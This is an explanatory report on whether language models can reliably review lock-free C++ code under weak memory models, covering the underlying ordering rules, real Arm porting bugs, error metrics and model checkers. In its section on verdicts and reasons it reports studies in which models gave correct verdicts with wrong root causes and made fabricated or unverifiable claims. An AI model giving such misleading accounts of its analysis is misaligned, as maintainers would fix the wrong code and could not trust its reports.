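# Can language models reliably review lock-free concurrent code under weak memory models?

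## Lock-free code and why memory order makes it hard to review

Lock-free code lets several threads of a program work on the same data without locks. A thread is a single stream of instructions, and a program may run many threads at once on different processor cores, all sharing one memory. Programmers ordinarily stop threads from interfering with each other by making each one take a lock before touching the shared data and release it afterwards, while the others wait. Lock-free code instead relies on atomic operations, which are reads and writes that no other thread can observe half done. Strictly speaking, code is lock-free only if at least one thread always finishes its operation in a finite number of steps, however long other threads stall. A thread that the operating system suspends mid-operation therefore cannot bring the rest to a halt.

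Lock-free code is usually short but hard to check. Processors and compilers reorder memory operations to save time, so the operations may appear to other threads in a different order from the one in the source. The memory model limits this reordering by defining which values a read may return when several threads share memory. Intel processors, Arm processors and the C++ language each have a different memory model, so a one-word mistake can be harmless on the machine where the tests run but corrupt data on another. Running the program may not reveal every behavior the memory model permits, so the reviewer, whether an engineer or a language model, has to work out what those behaviors are.

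### Message passing

The standard illustration is a two-thread program known as message passing. Two shared variables, `data` and `flag`, start at 0. The writer stores 1 in `data` and then 1 in `flag`, to announce that the data is ready. The reader loads `flag` and then `data`. There are four conceivable results:

| `flag` | `data` | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The reader ran before either write reached it |
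| 0 | 1 | The reader checked the flag too early; the data arrived before its second read |
| 1 | 1 | The message arrived |
| 1 | 0 | The flag is up, but the data is old |

Only the last is a problem, and it cannot happen under sequential consistency, the most natural reading of the program. Leslie Lamport defined sequential consistency in 1979. It requires that the result be one that could arise if all operations ran one at a time, in a single order that keeps each thread's operations in program order. Two threads with two operations each can interleave in six ways. One gives 0 and 0, four give 0 and 1, one gives 1 and 1, and none gives a raised flag with old data.

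Real hardware does not keep to this. *Weak Memory Model Formalisms*, a survey by Su and Colvin (2025), describes two ways an Arm processor can produce the fourth result. The writer's core can complete the store to `flag` before the store to `data`, since the two are independent and swapping them would not affect a program running alone. Or the stores can complete in order, but the reader's core speculatively reads `data` before its read of `flag` has completed. A repair therefore has to constrain the order of memory accesses in both threads.

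C and C++ let the programmer state how much ordering each atomic operation needs by attaching a memory order to it. A *relaxed* operation is atomic but doesn't order accesses to other locations. A *release* write keeps the thread's earlier reads and writes from moving after it. An *acquire* read keeps the thread's later reads and writes from moving before it. *Sequentially consistent* ordering, the default, also puts all operations that use it in a single global order. If every operation in message passing is relaxed, C++ permits all four results. If the write to `flag` is a release and the read of `flag` is an acquire, it permits only the first three, even when the accesses to `data` are relaxed.

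Two definitions explain the difference. The C++ standard sets them out in its subclause *Data races*, and Lahav (2024), in *Weak memory models in programming language semantics*, condenses them into a few relations. The first is happens-before. Write *po* for program order, the order within one thread, and *sw* for synchronises-with, which links a release write to an acquire read that takes its value from that write. Leaving locks and a few rarer features aside,

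hb = (po ∪ sw)⁺

where the ⁺ means that a chain of links counts as a link. The second is coherence: all threads agree on one order of the writes to any single location, and a read may not return a value older than a write that happens before it.

Suppose the reader in the release/acquire version reads 1 from `flag`. That value came from the release write, so *sw* links that write to the read. The write of `data` precedes the write of `flag` in program order, and the read of `data` follows the read of `flag`. A chain of *po*, *sw* and *po* therefore leads from the write of `data` to the read of `data`, and coherence rules out the initial 0. If either `flag` operation is relaxed, the *sw* link disappears and the reader can get 0 from `data`. Coherence alone doesn't prevent this, because it orders the writes to `data` and the writes to `flag` separately, with no order between them.

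Most real programs pass ordinary, non-atomic data this way, which risks more than reading a stale value. A data race occurs when two threads access the same location, at least one of them writes, at least one access is non-atomic, and happens-before does not order the two. The C++ standard leaves the behaviour of the whole program undefined if it contains a data race, as it does when a relaxed flag guards an ordinary variable, regardless of what the hardware would do. *Why Undefined Semantics for C++ Data Races?*, a note by Hans Boehm, who worked on the standard's rules for threads, gives one reason for this rule. On Arm or PowerPC, a thread that receives a pointer to a new object may read the object's table of functions before it is filled in and jump to an arbitrary address. Preventing this would require a barrier (an instruction that stops certain reorderings across it) in the construction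 of every such object, and there was little support for adding that overhead.

### Store buffering and the weaker memory models

A memory model is weak, or relaxed, if it permits results that sequential consistency forbids. Two classic examples come from Sun Microsystems' SPARC processors. Under total store order (TSO), a core's writes reach memory in program order, but a later read may take effect before an earlier write to a different location. Partial store order (PSO) also allows writes to different locations to be reordered. Intel and AMD's x86 processors follow a version of TSO. Arm is weaker than both TSO and PSO. It allows reads and writes to different locations to be reordered unless a dependency, a barrier, or an acquire or release instruction keeps them in order.

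The store buffering litmus test distinguishes TSO from sequential consistency, which message passing does not, since both models forbid its bad result. (A litmus test is a tiny multi-threaded program used to ask whether a particular final state can occur under a given memory model.) In store buffering, *x* and *y* are both initially 0. One thread writes 1 to *x* and then reads *y*, while the other writes 1 to *y* and then reads *x*. Under sequential consistency, whichever read comes last follows both writes, so it must return 1. On x86 both reads can return 0, because each core puts its writes in a private queue, the store buffer, which drains into memory a little later. Both cores can queue their writes and then read 0 from memory before either queue drains. Dekker's algorithm for mutual exclusion uses this pattern. Each thread announces that it wants to enter a protected region and then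 checks whether the other has done so, and if both checks return 0, both threads enter.

Release and acquire labels do not prevent this. Each read returned an initial value rather than the other thread's write, so there is no synchronises-with link to establish a happens-before order between the threads. Lahav shows that to prevent it, the programmer has to either label all four accesses sequentially consistent or put a full barrier between the write and the read in both threads.

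| Memory model | Message passing: new flag, old data | Store buffering: both reads 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential consistency | forbidden | forbidden |
| TSO (x86) | forbidden | permitted |
| PSO | permitted | permitted |
| Arm, plain accesses | permitted | permitted |
| C++, all relaxed | permitted | permitted |
| C++, release writes and acquire reads | forbidden | permitted |
| C++, all sequentially consistent | forbidden | forbidden |

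The C++ memory model is weaker than Arm's in one respect. If two threads write to two different variables, C++ permits two reading threads to disagree about which write came first, even if every write is labelled release and every read acquire. Arm has formally ruled this out since 2017, and Su and Colvin name IBM's Power series as the only processors now on sale that allow it. So a reviewer who checks code against the C++ rules has to account for results that no Arm or x86 chip would produce by itself.

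### A one-word fault in a stack

The Treiber stack, one of the simplest lock-free data structures, is a linked list with a shared pointer, `top`, to its first node. To push a value, a thread fills in a new node and then swings `top` over to it with a compare-and-swap, an atomic operation that writes a new value only if the location still holds an expected old one. With the names of the memory orders abbreviated:

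```cpp
void push(int v) {
    Node* n = new Node;
    n->value = v;
    n->next  = top.load(relaxed);
    while (!top.compare_exchange_weak(n->next, n,
                release,      // on success; the fault is "relaxed" here
                relaxed)) {}  // on failure
}
```

If another thread has changed `top` in the meantime, the compare-and-swap fails, copies the current `top` into `n->next`, and the loop tries again.

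This is message passing with `value` and `next` as the data and `top` as the flag. If the code uses `relaxed` instead of `release`, an Arm core may make the new pointer visible before the contents of the node. A second thread that pops the node then reads an uninitialised `value` or an uninitialised `next` pointer, which the stack will go on to follow. This can happen even if the second thread correctly loads `top` with acquire, because the acquire has no release to pair with.

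In *LLM-Driven Synthesis of Concurrent Data Structures with SMR under Weak Memory*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, Dumitriu explains each memory order in the matching pop operation. Pop loads `top` with acquire, to pair with the release in push. It can load the node's `next` field relaxed, since the acquire has already made the node's contents visible. The compare-and-swap that removes the node uses release on success and relaxed on failure. Relaxed is enough on failure because the loop then loads `top` again with acquire. If the loop instead reused the value returned by the failed compare-and-swap, as push does above, relaxed would be a fault there too.

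A relaxed compare-and-swap is not always wrong. Suppose the one in pop were relaxed on success as well. It writes to `top` the address of a node that an earlier push filled in, and a later reader may get that address from pop's write instead of the push's. Under the C++ standard's rule for release sequences, a release write passes its ordering along an unbroken run of read-modify-write operations, such as compare-and-swap, on the same location, so the reader still synchronises with the original push. The edit that breaks push therefore leaves the nodes' contents safe in pop, a few lines further down, and a reviewer who searches for the word `relaxed` will find both.

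Arm publishes a runnable demonstration for programmers porting code from x86. One thread stores 42 in a new node and publishes the pointer with a relaxed write (a plain atomic store, simpler than the stack's compare-and-swap). Another thread waits for the pointer and checks that the node contains 42. Each run repeats this 100,000 times, and the instructions call for ten runs pinned to two cores to make the failure more likely. In the published recording, the first two runs finish without error and the third fails. With release and acquire in place, all ten runs on Arm pass. The happens-before argument is a better reason to trust the fix than these ten passes, because the faulty version also sometimes completes all 100,000 rounds.

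The faulty version ran without an error on an Intel Xeon. Arm shows only one run on that processor, but x86 hardware could not have failed in this way. Under TSO, a core's writes reach memory in order, so the contents of a node always arrive before the pointer to it. The stack is also protected because the x86 compare-and-swap instruction acts as a full barrier, whatever memory order the source code specifies. The relaxed and release versions of push normally compile to the same x86 instructions, and when they do, testing on x86 cannot tell them apart.

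This protection covers only the hardware. The compiler transforms the program under the C++ rules, and with a relaxed compare-and-swap those rules let it move the store to `n->value` below the publication of the pointer, even on x86. Lahav notes that today's compilers mostly optimise non-atomic accesses and leave atomic ones alone, which reduces the risk for `top` but not for the node's ordinary fields. Lahav also gives an example in which a thread reads `data`, then `flag`, then `data` again, and the compiler reuses the first value of `data` for the second read. The thread can then see a raised flag and old data on any hardware, including a sequentially consistent machine. A new compiler version or a higher optimisation level can expose such a fault in unchanged code.

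### Reused addresses and freed memory

Two more hazards would exist even under sequential consistency. One is the ABA problem. Compare-and-swap checks only that a location holds the expected value, so it can't detect that the value changed and then changed back. Suppose thread 1 starts a pop. It reads that `top` points to node A and that the node after A is B, and then the operating system suspends it. Thread 2 pops A and B, frees both, and pushes a new node, which the memory allocator places at A's old address. Thread 1 resumes, finds `top` equal to A, and its compare-and-swap succeeds. The stack now begins at B, which is freed memory. Dumitriu's stack guards against this by packing a counter next to the pointer and adding one at each pop, so the compare-and-swap fails even though the new node has A's address.

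The other hazard is unsafe reclamation. After a thread unlinks a node, other threads may still hold its address, and if the first thread frees the node, they will read freed memory. Lock-based code mostly avoids this problem because only the thread holding the lock can access the node. Lock-free code needs a protocol that delays the freeing. In the best-known one, Maged Michael's hazard pointers, each thread publishes the address it is about to use, and a thread frees a removed node only after scanning all the published addresses and not finding that node's address among them.

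Hazard pointers also depend on memory order. A reader writes its announcement and then checks that the node is still in the structure. A reclaiming thread unlinks the node and then reads the announcements. This is the store buffering pattern, and release and acquire labels do not stop both reads from returning old values. If that happens, the reader treats the node as safe while the other thread frees it. Even a correct implementation of hazard pointers does not suit every structure. Dumitriu describes how, in the original Harris linked list, a thread may follow a chain of nodes already marked for deletion and reach one that another thread has just reclaimed.

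### Faults that moving from x86 to Arm has uncovered

For years most server software ran only on x86, where its memory-ordering bugs could be harmless. That changed when the large cloud companies began to adopt Arm.

The best documented case comes from MongoDB, a database whose storage engine keeps newly inserted entries in a lock-free skip list (a sorted linked list with extra levels of pointers that speed up searching). On 4 January 2023, a stress test on an Arm machine stopped because two keys were in the wrong order. According to MongoDB, the search needed each comparison to use data at least as recent as the one before, but the code did not enforce this, and Arm processors were executing the reads out of order. In rare cases, the database then wrote a document or an index entry to disk in the wrong place, because release builds did not recheck the order. The bug affected releases 4.2.0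 to 6.2.0 on Arm and POWER, but not on x86. Engineers had seen a similar failure earlier and set it aside because they could not reproduce it.

The fix was one read barrier. In a later write-up, MongoDB explains why the fault was so hard to see. When the search moves along a level of the list, the address of its next read depends on the value it has just read, and Arm keeps such dependent reads in order. When the search drops down a level, it steps to the neighbouring pointer, so there is no dependency to keep the reads in order. The engineers confirmed this by testing a barrier on each path, and only the barrier on the second path removed the fault. In the source, the two paths are adjacent branches of one `if`, each with a one-line pointer assignment. The write-up also retracts the team's plausible argument that a compiler optimisation could not be to blame because the fault would then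 have shown up on x86 too. Compilers may optimise differently for different architectures. In *Review potential places that need a barrier for ARM*, Qu then opened a search of the rest of the code base, and MongoDB found another routine of the same skip list that could read stale data.

Apache Kudu, another storage system, had a concurrent search tree that had barely changed in 11 years. On Arm, a test of simultaneous insertions sometimes left nodes in the wrong order. The patch *Concurrent binary tree memory barriers fixed*, which Alexey Serbin merged, traces this to memory orders that were too weak, including one on a write that already had release semantics. That write marked a node to warn readers that a change was coming. Release semantics keep earlier operations from moving after the write but don't keep later ones from moving before it, so the change could become visible before the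 warning. A reviewer who checked only that the write had release semantics would have missed the bug.

Compilers and locks have had the same problem. In *Memory fence on writes to MutVar/Array missing on ARM*, a bug ticket for the main Haskell compiler, GHC, developers trying the compiler on Arm report that it seemed to lack a barrier between writing a structure's fields and writing the pointer to it. This is the same error as in the faulty push, but in generated code. In *VSync*, Oberhauser, Chehab and colleagues (2021) describe a lock in a Huawei product that was missing an acquire barrier after engineers ported it from x86 to Arm. It caused serious data corruption, and they reproduced the failure on real hardware.

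In PostgreSQL, another database, even diagnosing the bug was difficult. Tests failed intermittently, and only on Windows on Arm with compiler optimisation on. Burd (2025), in *Fix ARM64/MSVC atomic memory ordering issues on Win11*, concluded that the atomic operations and the spinlock (a lock whose waiters poll in a loop) lacked barriers, and proposed changing them all. Another developer then pointed out a compiler setting, and Burd found that with it, only the unlock operation needed to change. That operation already had a barrier, but it stopped only the compiler, not the processor, from reordering memory accesses. Bossart (2026) closed the thread on 7 January, seven weeks after the first message.

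These are cases that somebody noticed and wrote up, so they don't show how common such faults are. Google's move from x86 to Arm gives a rough idea. In *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale*, Christopher, Crossan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the 38,156 code changes in that migration. The problems in the first large services to move included "memory ordering issues hidden by x86", but only 12 of the changes (about 0.03 per cent) went into the category for memory models and concurrency. Those 12 came to 49 lines in all, with a median of two lines each. This figure understates the number of faults, because Google had run its tests under race detectors for years, and application owners had fixed many races before the migration began.

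## What reliable review would require

Google's figures suggest that ordering bugs are rare, so a reviewer that approved every change would almost always be right but would catch no bugs. For a stated kind of code and memory model, a reliable reviewer is therefore one that rarely misses real bugs, rarely raises false alarms, gives correct reasons for its alarms, and answers the same way when someone repeats or rewords the question. The acceptable error rate depends on how the maintainer uses the answers, and is much higher for a reviewer that suggests where to look than for one that merges patches on its own.

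### Verdict, reason, counterexample and proof

A reviewer can deliver a verdict, a reason for it, a counterexample, or a proof that no bug exists. The faulty Treiber stack push shows how much these differ. Its compare-and-swap publishes a new node with `relaxed` ordering on success, where it needs `release`.

The bare verdict "this function has a bug" is correct here, but a coin toss would produce it half the time. The maintainer would also still have to work out which of the function's three memory orders to change.

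The push function is wrong because nothing orders the writes to the node's fields before the write that publishes its address. Several wrong explanations sound just as plausible. The function also uses `relaxed` for the first load of `top` and for the failure of the compare-and-swap. Both uses are harmless, because push only copies the old pointer and never dereferences it. The stack example in the C++ reference pages that openSUSE distributes has both. Rust's *treiber stack dynamic*, a test program for the Miri interpreter, loads `top` with acquire instead. A reviewer who had seen that version might blame the relaxed load. If the maintainer then changed it to acquire, the stack would still publish uninitialised nodes.

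A reviewer might also blame freed memory, which is a real danger in many such stacks, but fixing that with hazard pointers, for example, would not add the release missing from the faulty push. Debian's *stack.cpp*, an example for the Relacy race detector, has a push with the correct release order, yet according to a comment at the top, the test fails with "access to freed memory".

Language models sometimes give correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a C function that reads out of bounds through a call to `strncpy`. The model correctly classified the function as vulnerable, but attributed the flaw to a later `sprintf` and described the `strncpy` as good practice. A developer who followed this explanation would fix the wrong line. Across ten other language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4,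 30.3 per cent of correct verdicts rested on wrong reasoning. Lu and colleagues count a correct alarm with the wrong root cause as a miss, which is the right rule if someone will act on the explanation.

In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) tested newer language models on 64 use-after-free bugs, each in a buggy and a fixed version. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict 59 to 60 per cent of the time, but identified the correct type of bug in only 13 to 16 per cent of cases. They flagged both versions in 33 to 44 per cent of the pairs. When a model also flags the fixed version, its flag on the buggy one is poor evidence that it found the bug. Hu and colleagues also report that about 60 per cent of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. Claude Sonnet 5 seems to account for much of that figure, as it cited outside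 facts in 44 per cent of its responses, often wrongly. The two OpenAI models almost never did so, and made unverifiable claims in 19 and 28 per cent of their responses.

Hu and colleagues studied one type of memory-safety bug, and Lu and colleagues studied 26 types of weakness, so neither study shows how large the problem is for lock-free code. But their paired design suits lock-free code well, since the faulty push and its repair differ by a single word.

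A counterexample is a concrete execution that goes wrong. For the faulty push it has three steps:

1. Thread 1 fills in a node's `value` and `next`, and its relaxed compare-and-swap writes the node's address to `top`.
2. Thread 2, in pop, loads `top` with acquire and gets that address.
3. Thread 2 reads `value` and gets whatever the memory held before.

The third step is legal because the acquire has no release to pair with. Since `value` is an ordinary field, the execution also contains a data race.

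A maintainer can check these steps without trusting whoever wrote them, and recheck them after a repair. The execution remains possible if the repair changes only the first load of `top`, but not if it adds the release. The counterexample must specify its memory model, since x86 hardware cannot produce this execution.

A proof that no bug exists is the most demanding of the four. No valid proof exists for the faulty push under the C++ memory model, so a reviewer that offers one has made a mistake. A reviewer could correctly prove that the same function publishes nodes safely under TSO if the compiler keeps its operations in source order, but that proof would not help a maintainer who ships on Arm.

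Even a correct result for the repaired push has limits. Rust's *treiber_stack_dynamic.default_R1W2.stderr* records that GenMC, a model checker, explored 22 executions of the Miri test program with one thread popping and two pushing, and found no errors. Each thread performs one operation, and the program never frees a popped node, so the result doesn't cover the ABA problem or unsafe reclamation, which both require a thread to have freed memory.

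*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the rules of SV-COMP, the largest competition for automatic verifiers. In the competition's regular data-race category, a tool that reports a race earns its point only if a separate program confirms the accompanying evidence. A tool that reports no race needs no such confirmation, because the competition does not yet support a format for that evidence.

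### Measuring errors

Every verdict on a change is one of four kinds. A true positive (TP) is an alarm about a real bug, and a false positive (FP) is a false alarm. A true negative (TN) is a sound change that the reviewer passes, and a false negative (FN) is a bug that the reviewer misses.

Suppose, for illustration, that a project receives 10,000 changes, 200 of which contain an ordering bug, and that its reviewer correctly judges 90 per cent of both the good and the bad changes. The reviewer catches 180 of the bad changes and misses 20. It passes 8,820 of the 9,800 good changes and raises false alarms on the other 980. The last column below gives the figures for a reviewer that approves everything.

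| Measure | Formula | 90% reviewer | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 0% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 90% | 100% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 15.5% | undefined |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 26.5% | 0% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all changes | 90% | 98% |

The useless reviewer scores higher on accuracy because most changes are sound. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, avoids this by leaving out true negatives.

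Precision matters most to the people who have to read the alarms. Here they would investigate 1,160 alarms to find 180 bugs. Write *s* for sensitivity, *c* for specificity and *b* for the base rate, the share of changes that have a bug. Then

precision = *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*))

When *b* is small, precision depends mainly on how often good changes trigger false alarms. In this example, raising sensitivity to 100 per cent would lift precision only to 16.9 per cent. To make half the alarms real at the original sensitivity, specificity would have to rise from 90 to about 98.2 per cent. If only 3 changes in 10,000 had a bug, close to the share of Google's migration changes that concerned memory models and concurrency, about one alarm in 370 would be real at the original sensitivity and specificity.

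For the same reason, precision on a benchmark is a poor guide to precision in use. On a test set that is half buggy, the 90 per cent reviewer would have a precision of 90 per cent. Hu and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.6-sol imply a sensitivity of about 56 per cent and a specificity of 62 per cent, so about 60 per cent of its alarms on their balanced set are real. With the same error rates and a 2 per cent base rate, about 3 per cent of its alarms would be real.

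One could instead weight errors by how serious they are. SV-COMP deducts 32 points for declaring a faulty program correct and 16 for a false alarm, and awards 2 for a correct proof and 1 for a correctly reported bug. But heavy penalties don't make up for a sample in which most changes are correct. If a verdict alone were enough to score, the 90 per cent reviewer would earn 1,500 points on the 10,000 changes, and the one that approves everything would earn 13,200. Sensitivity and specificity are harder to misread than any single score if they are reported separately and with the base rate.

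### Statistical reliability and soundness

These measures describe statistical reliability, which is an error rate measured on a population of code. Soundness here means instead that a check misses no bug of a given type within stated limits, such as a memory model, a number of threads and a test program. In a lecture on program analysis, Smaragdakis points out that "sound" can mean either no misses or no false alarms, depending on the claim being made. It means no misses for a verifier, which is meant to show that no other bugs exist, and no false alarms for a bug detector, which is meant to show that the bugs it reports are real.

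A maintainer can use measured error rates to estimate the probability that a reviewed change contains a bug. In the example, that probability is 1 in 50 before review, about 1 in 440 after a pass, and roughly 1 in 6 after an alarm. These odds hold only if the incoming code resembles the test code and nobody has changed the language model or the prompt. They also average over different kinds of bug. The 20 misses might be scattered at random, or they might all be cases of store buffering, in which case a pass is little evidence that an implementation of hazard pointers is correct. A second reviewer adds little if it makes the same errors.

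The test also needs enough bugs to measure sensitivity precisely. A reviewer that catches 18 of 20 bugs has an observed sensitivity of 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 70 to 97 per cent. With 180 of 200, the interval narrows to about 85 to 93 per cent. Even a reviewer that catches all 50 bugs in a test could have a true miss rate of nearly 6 per cent, and no finite test of this kind can establish that the rate is zero.

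If a sound checker finds no race in a program under the C++ memory model, the maintainer can rule out races in that program under that model, however unusual the code. This assumes the checker itself is correct. The result gives no probability for faults outside the limits of the check, such as a fault that needs four threads when the check covered only three.

Repeated testing is not a sound check, because a tool may be unable to produce every outcome that the memory model permits. Rust's *2w2w weak*, another Miri test, has a permitted outcome that Miri cannot produce by itself with any random seed, though GenMC finds it. A million clean runs in Miri would therefore be no evidence against that outcome.

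### Consistency

A language model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency separately from accuracy. They run each task several times, take the share of successes *p*, and average (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. The score is 1 if every task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task succeeds half the time.

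Two reviewers can both be right 90 per cent of the time and still differ on this score. One that always fails on the same tenth of the changes scores 1, while one with a 10 per cent chance of error on every change scores 0.64 over many runs. The second is less consistent but easier to improve. A majority vote over three independent runs would make it right 97 per cent of the time, but would not help the first, which makes the same errors on every run.

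Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 language models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on general assistant and customer-service tasks, with five runs of each. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller ones were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Sensitivity to rewording varied widely. They measured it as accuracy on reworded instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. A reviewer could therefore get a perfect score even if rewording changed its verdict on many pieces of code, as long as the new correct verdicts offset the new errors. For code review, a better measure would be the number of code changes on which the verdict flips.

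A reviewer should give the same answer when a question is reworded, but a different one when the code changes in a way that matters. *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs* offers a way to test this. A neighbourhood is a set of similar but not equivalent questions, made by varying the parameters of one template. Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson, of Imperial College, wrote 60 Python programming templates with 100 variations each, and put every question to 22 language models five times at each of two settings. Even the best models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did unusually badly on 9 to 14 of the 60 neighbourhoods. Answers sometimes varied even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness.

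They report three scores for each neighbourhood: the share of all answers that are correct, the share of questions answered correctly at least once, and the share answered correctly every time. For yes-or-no verdicts, the second score is nearly worthless, because five coin tosses give at least one right answer 97 per cent of the time. All five are right only 3 per cent of the time, so the third score is the most useful.

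A good test set would be the versions of the Treiber stack's push operation that differ only in their memory orders. Leaving out the rarely used consume order, current C++ allows three orders for the first load, five for a successful compare-and-swap and three for a failed one, which gives 45 versions. If pop is correct and nobody frees nodes, the 27 versions whose success order includes release semantics are safe and the other 18 are faulty. A reviewer that flagged every version containing the word `relaxed` would be consistent under any rewording, but right on only 26 of the 45.

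Honarvar and colleagues tested code generation by older language models, and they warn against extending the scores to parameter values outside the sets they sampled. Likewise, a perfect score on all 45 versions of push would not show whether the reviewer could find a store-buffering fault in hazard pointers.

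## What model checkers and memory-model tools can establish

Software can determine the right verdict for each of those 45 versions of push, because a memory model is a set of exact rules and a small test has finitely many executions to check against them. The tools differ in how much code they can handle and in what it means when they find no errors.

| Tool | Input | What a clean result means |
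|---|---|---|
| herd7 | A litmus test and a file of memory-model rules | No permitted execution ends in the stated final state |
| GenMC | A C or C++ program that exercises the code | No permitted execution of that program, up to any loop bound, has an error of the kinds GenMC detects |
| Dartagnan | Code, a file of memory-model rules, a property and a loop bound | No permitted execution within the bound breaks the property |
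| RELINCHE | A data structure and a simple reference version of it | No program making up to a set number of calls gets a result the reference could not give |
| C11Tester | A program and its tests | No error in the executions it simulated |
| ThreadSanitizer | A program compiled with extra checks, and its tests | No data race found in the runs that took place |
| KCSAN | A Linux kernel compiled with extra checks, and a workload | No data race found on the accesses it sampled |

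### How herd7 decides a litmus test

herd7 is a simulator for litmus tests. Alglave, Maranget and Tautschnig (2013), in *Herding cats*, introduced the original herd, whose users supply the memory model as a short text file. Their file for IBM's Power processors takes less than a page.

The simulator treats an execution as a graph. Its nodes are the individual reads and writes, and it has four kinds of edge:

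- Program order (*po*) links the operations of one thread in the order of the source.
- Reads-from (*rf*) links a write to each read that takes its value.
- Coherence (*co*) puts all the writes to one location in order.
- From-read (*fr*) links a read to every write that comes later in coherence than the one it read.

herd7 first lists the reads and writes of each thread. It then enumerates the candidate executions, which are all the ways to give each read a source and to order the writes to each location. It throws out every candidate that breaks a rule of the memory model. If any surviving candidate ends in the state the test describes, the memory model permits that state.

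Message passing has four operations besides the initial zeros: *a* writes 1 to `data`, *b* writes 1 to `flag`, *c* reads `flag`, and *d* reads `data`. Each read can return either the initial 0 or the new 1, and the writes to each location have only one possible order, since the initial value comes first. That gives four candidates, one for each row of the results table in the first section. In the bad one, *c* reads from *b*, and *d* reads the initial 0. Because *a* overwrites that 0, there is a from-read edge from *d* to *a*.

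Nagarajan (2026), in *Do Apple M-Series Processors Enforce the Compound Memory Model?*, states the memory models of Arm and x86 with the same three rules. One is that the accesses to any single location must fit one order. Another is that no other thread's write may fall between the read and the write of an atomic read-modify-write. The bad candidate breaks neither. The remaining rule settles the matter:

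ppo ∪ rfe ∪ coe ∪ fre contains no cycle

Preserved program order, *ppo*, is the set of pairs of operations in one thread that the memory model keeps in order. The final *e* means that an edge connects operations in different threads. The bad candidate already has the edges *b* → *c* and *d* → *a*, so the cycle closes only if *ppo* contains both *a* → *b* and *c* → *d*.

| Memory model and labels | *a* → *b* kept? | *c* → *d* kept? | Old data after a new flag |
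|---|---|---|---|
| x86 | yes | yes | forbidden |
| PSO | no | yes | permitted |
| Arm, plain accesses | no | no | permitted |
| Arm, release write only | yes | no | permitted |
| Arm, release write and acquire read | yes | yes | forbidden |

herd7's result is exact for the given test and rules, and when it finds that an outcome is permitted, it provides a graph that a person can check. However, it has to enumerate the possible executions, and their number grows quickly. Six writes to one location can be ordered in 720 ways, even before counting which write each read could take its value from. herd7 also doesn't support loops, so someone has to reduce real code to a few lines before the tool can check it.

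### A ring buffer that failed with a newer Arm instruction

Vithanage and Liljedahl (2025), in *When a barrier does not block*, did this for a fault in DPDK, a library for fast network processing. DPDK passes items between threads through a ring buffer, a fixed-size circular queue. Threads that add items advance a counter called `producer_tail`, and threads that remove items advance `consumer_head`. The number of items available is `producer_tail` minus `consumer_head`. When engineers compiled the library to use a newer Arm instruction, its test program reported more items than the ring could hold.

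A log showed how this happened. The ring was empty, with both counters at 392469. One thread added an item and removed it, which moved both counters to 392470. A second thread then read the new `consumer_head` but the old `producer_tail`. Subtracting the head from the tail gave −1, which wraps around to a very large number in unsigned arithmetic.

This is the message-passing pattern again, with `producer_tail` as the data and `consumer_head` as the flag. The second thread had an acquire barrier between its two reads, but the first thread had advanced `consumer_head` with a relaxed compare-and-swap, so the barrier had no release to pair with. A reviewer who checked only for the barrier would have missed the fault.

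Arm's newer instruction for an acquire read, LDAPR, can be reordered before an earlier release write by the same core, unlike the older LDAR. With LDAPR, the first thread could read `producer_tail` back from its own store buffer and update `consumer_head` before the new `producer_tail` was visible to any other core. Compilers use LDAPR for C's acquire reads when the build options target a chip that supports it.

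Vithanage and Liljedahl reduced the code to one thread that adds and then removes an item, and another that reads the two counters. They moved the loops and conditions into the description of the final state. With LDAPR, 4 of the 16 outcomes showed the fault, and with LDAR none did. They then wrote the same test in C, and the rules of C also permitted the fault. The source code was therefore wrong, and using LDAR had hidden the fault.

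They also tested three repairs in herd7, and all three removed the bad outcome. The first made every access to the counters sequentially consistent. The second gave the compare-and-swap release ordering and the matching read acquire ordering. The third added no ordering and instead treated an impossible difference as zero. They chose the third, which was the fastest on an Arm server chip. herd7 confirmed only that the repairs work in the reduced test. They inferred the link to the real ring buffer themselves, with good reason, because the simulated fault matched the logged one step for step.

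### Checking whole programs

GenMC needs less reduction by hand. Kokologiannakis and Vafeiadis, in *GenMC*, describe it as a stateless model checker for C and C++ programs, meaning that it does not store every program state it has visited. It compiles the program to LLVM's intermediate code, replaces loops that merely wait with a single condition, bounds endless loops, and runs the result in an interpreter. Whenever a thread reads shared memory, GenMC works out which writes the memory model allows the read to take its value from. It continues with one of them and saves the others to try later.

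GenMC saves work by exploring each graph once, however many schedules lead to it. Under sequential consistency, the six interleavings of message passing produce only three graphs, because four of them produce the same one. The project's page, MPI-SWS's *GenMC*, describes the search as sound, complete and optimal, meaning that it visits every execution the memory model permits exactly once and spends no time on forbidden ones. If *N* threads wait for each other at a meeting point, they can arrive in *N*! orders, but GenMC explores only one.

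GenMC reports failed assertions, data races, uses of uninitialised or freed memory and some failures to terminate. With each error it prints the offending execution as a counterexample for the maintainer. Kokologiannakis and Vafeiadis ran it on a queue proposed for Crossbeam, a Rust concurrency library, and found a read of uninitialised memory. They also compared it with herd on litmus tests for the Linux kernel's memory model. GenMC needed less than 2 seconds and herd about 18 minutes, not counting a test they dropped because herd had not finished it in 42 hours. The two tools explored the same number of executions on all 32 tests that come with the kernel and on 75 of 78 others. The counts differed on the remaining three because the tools calculate dependencies between instructions differently.

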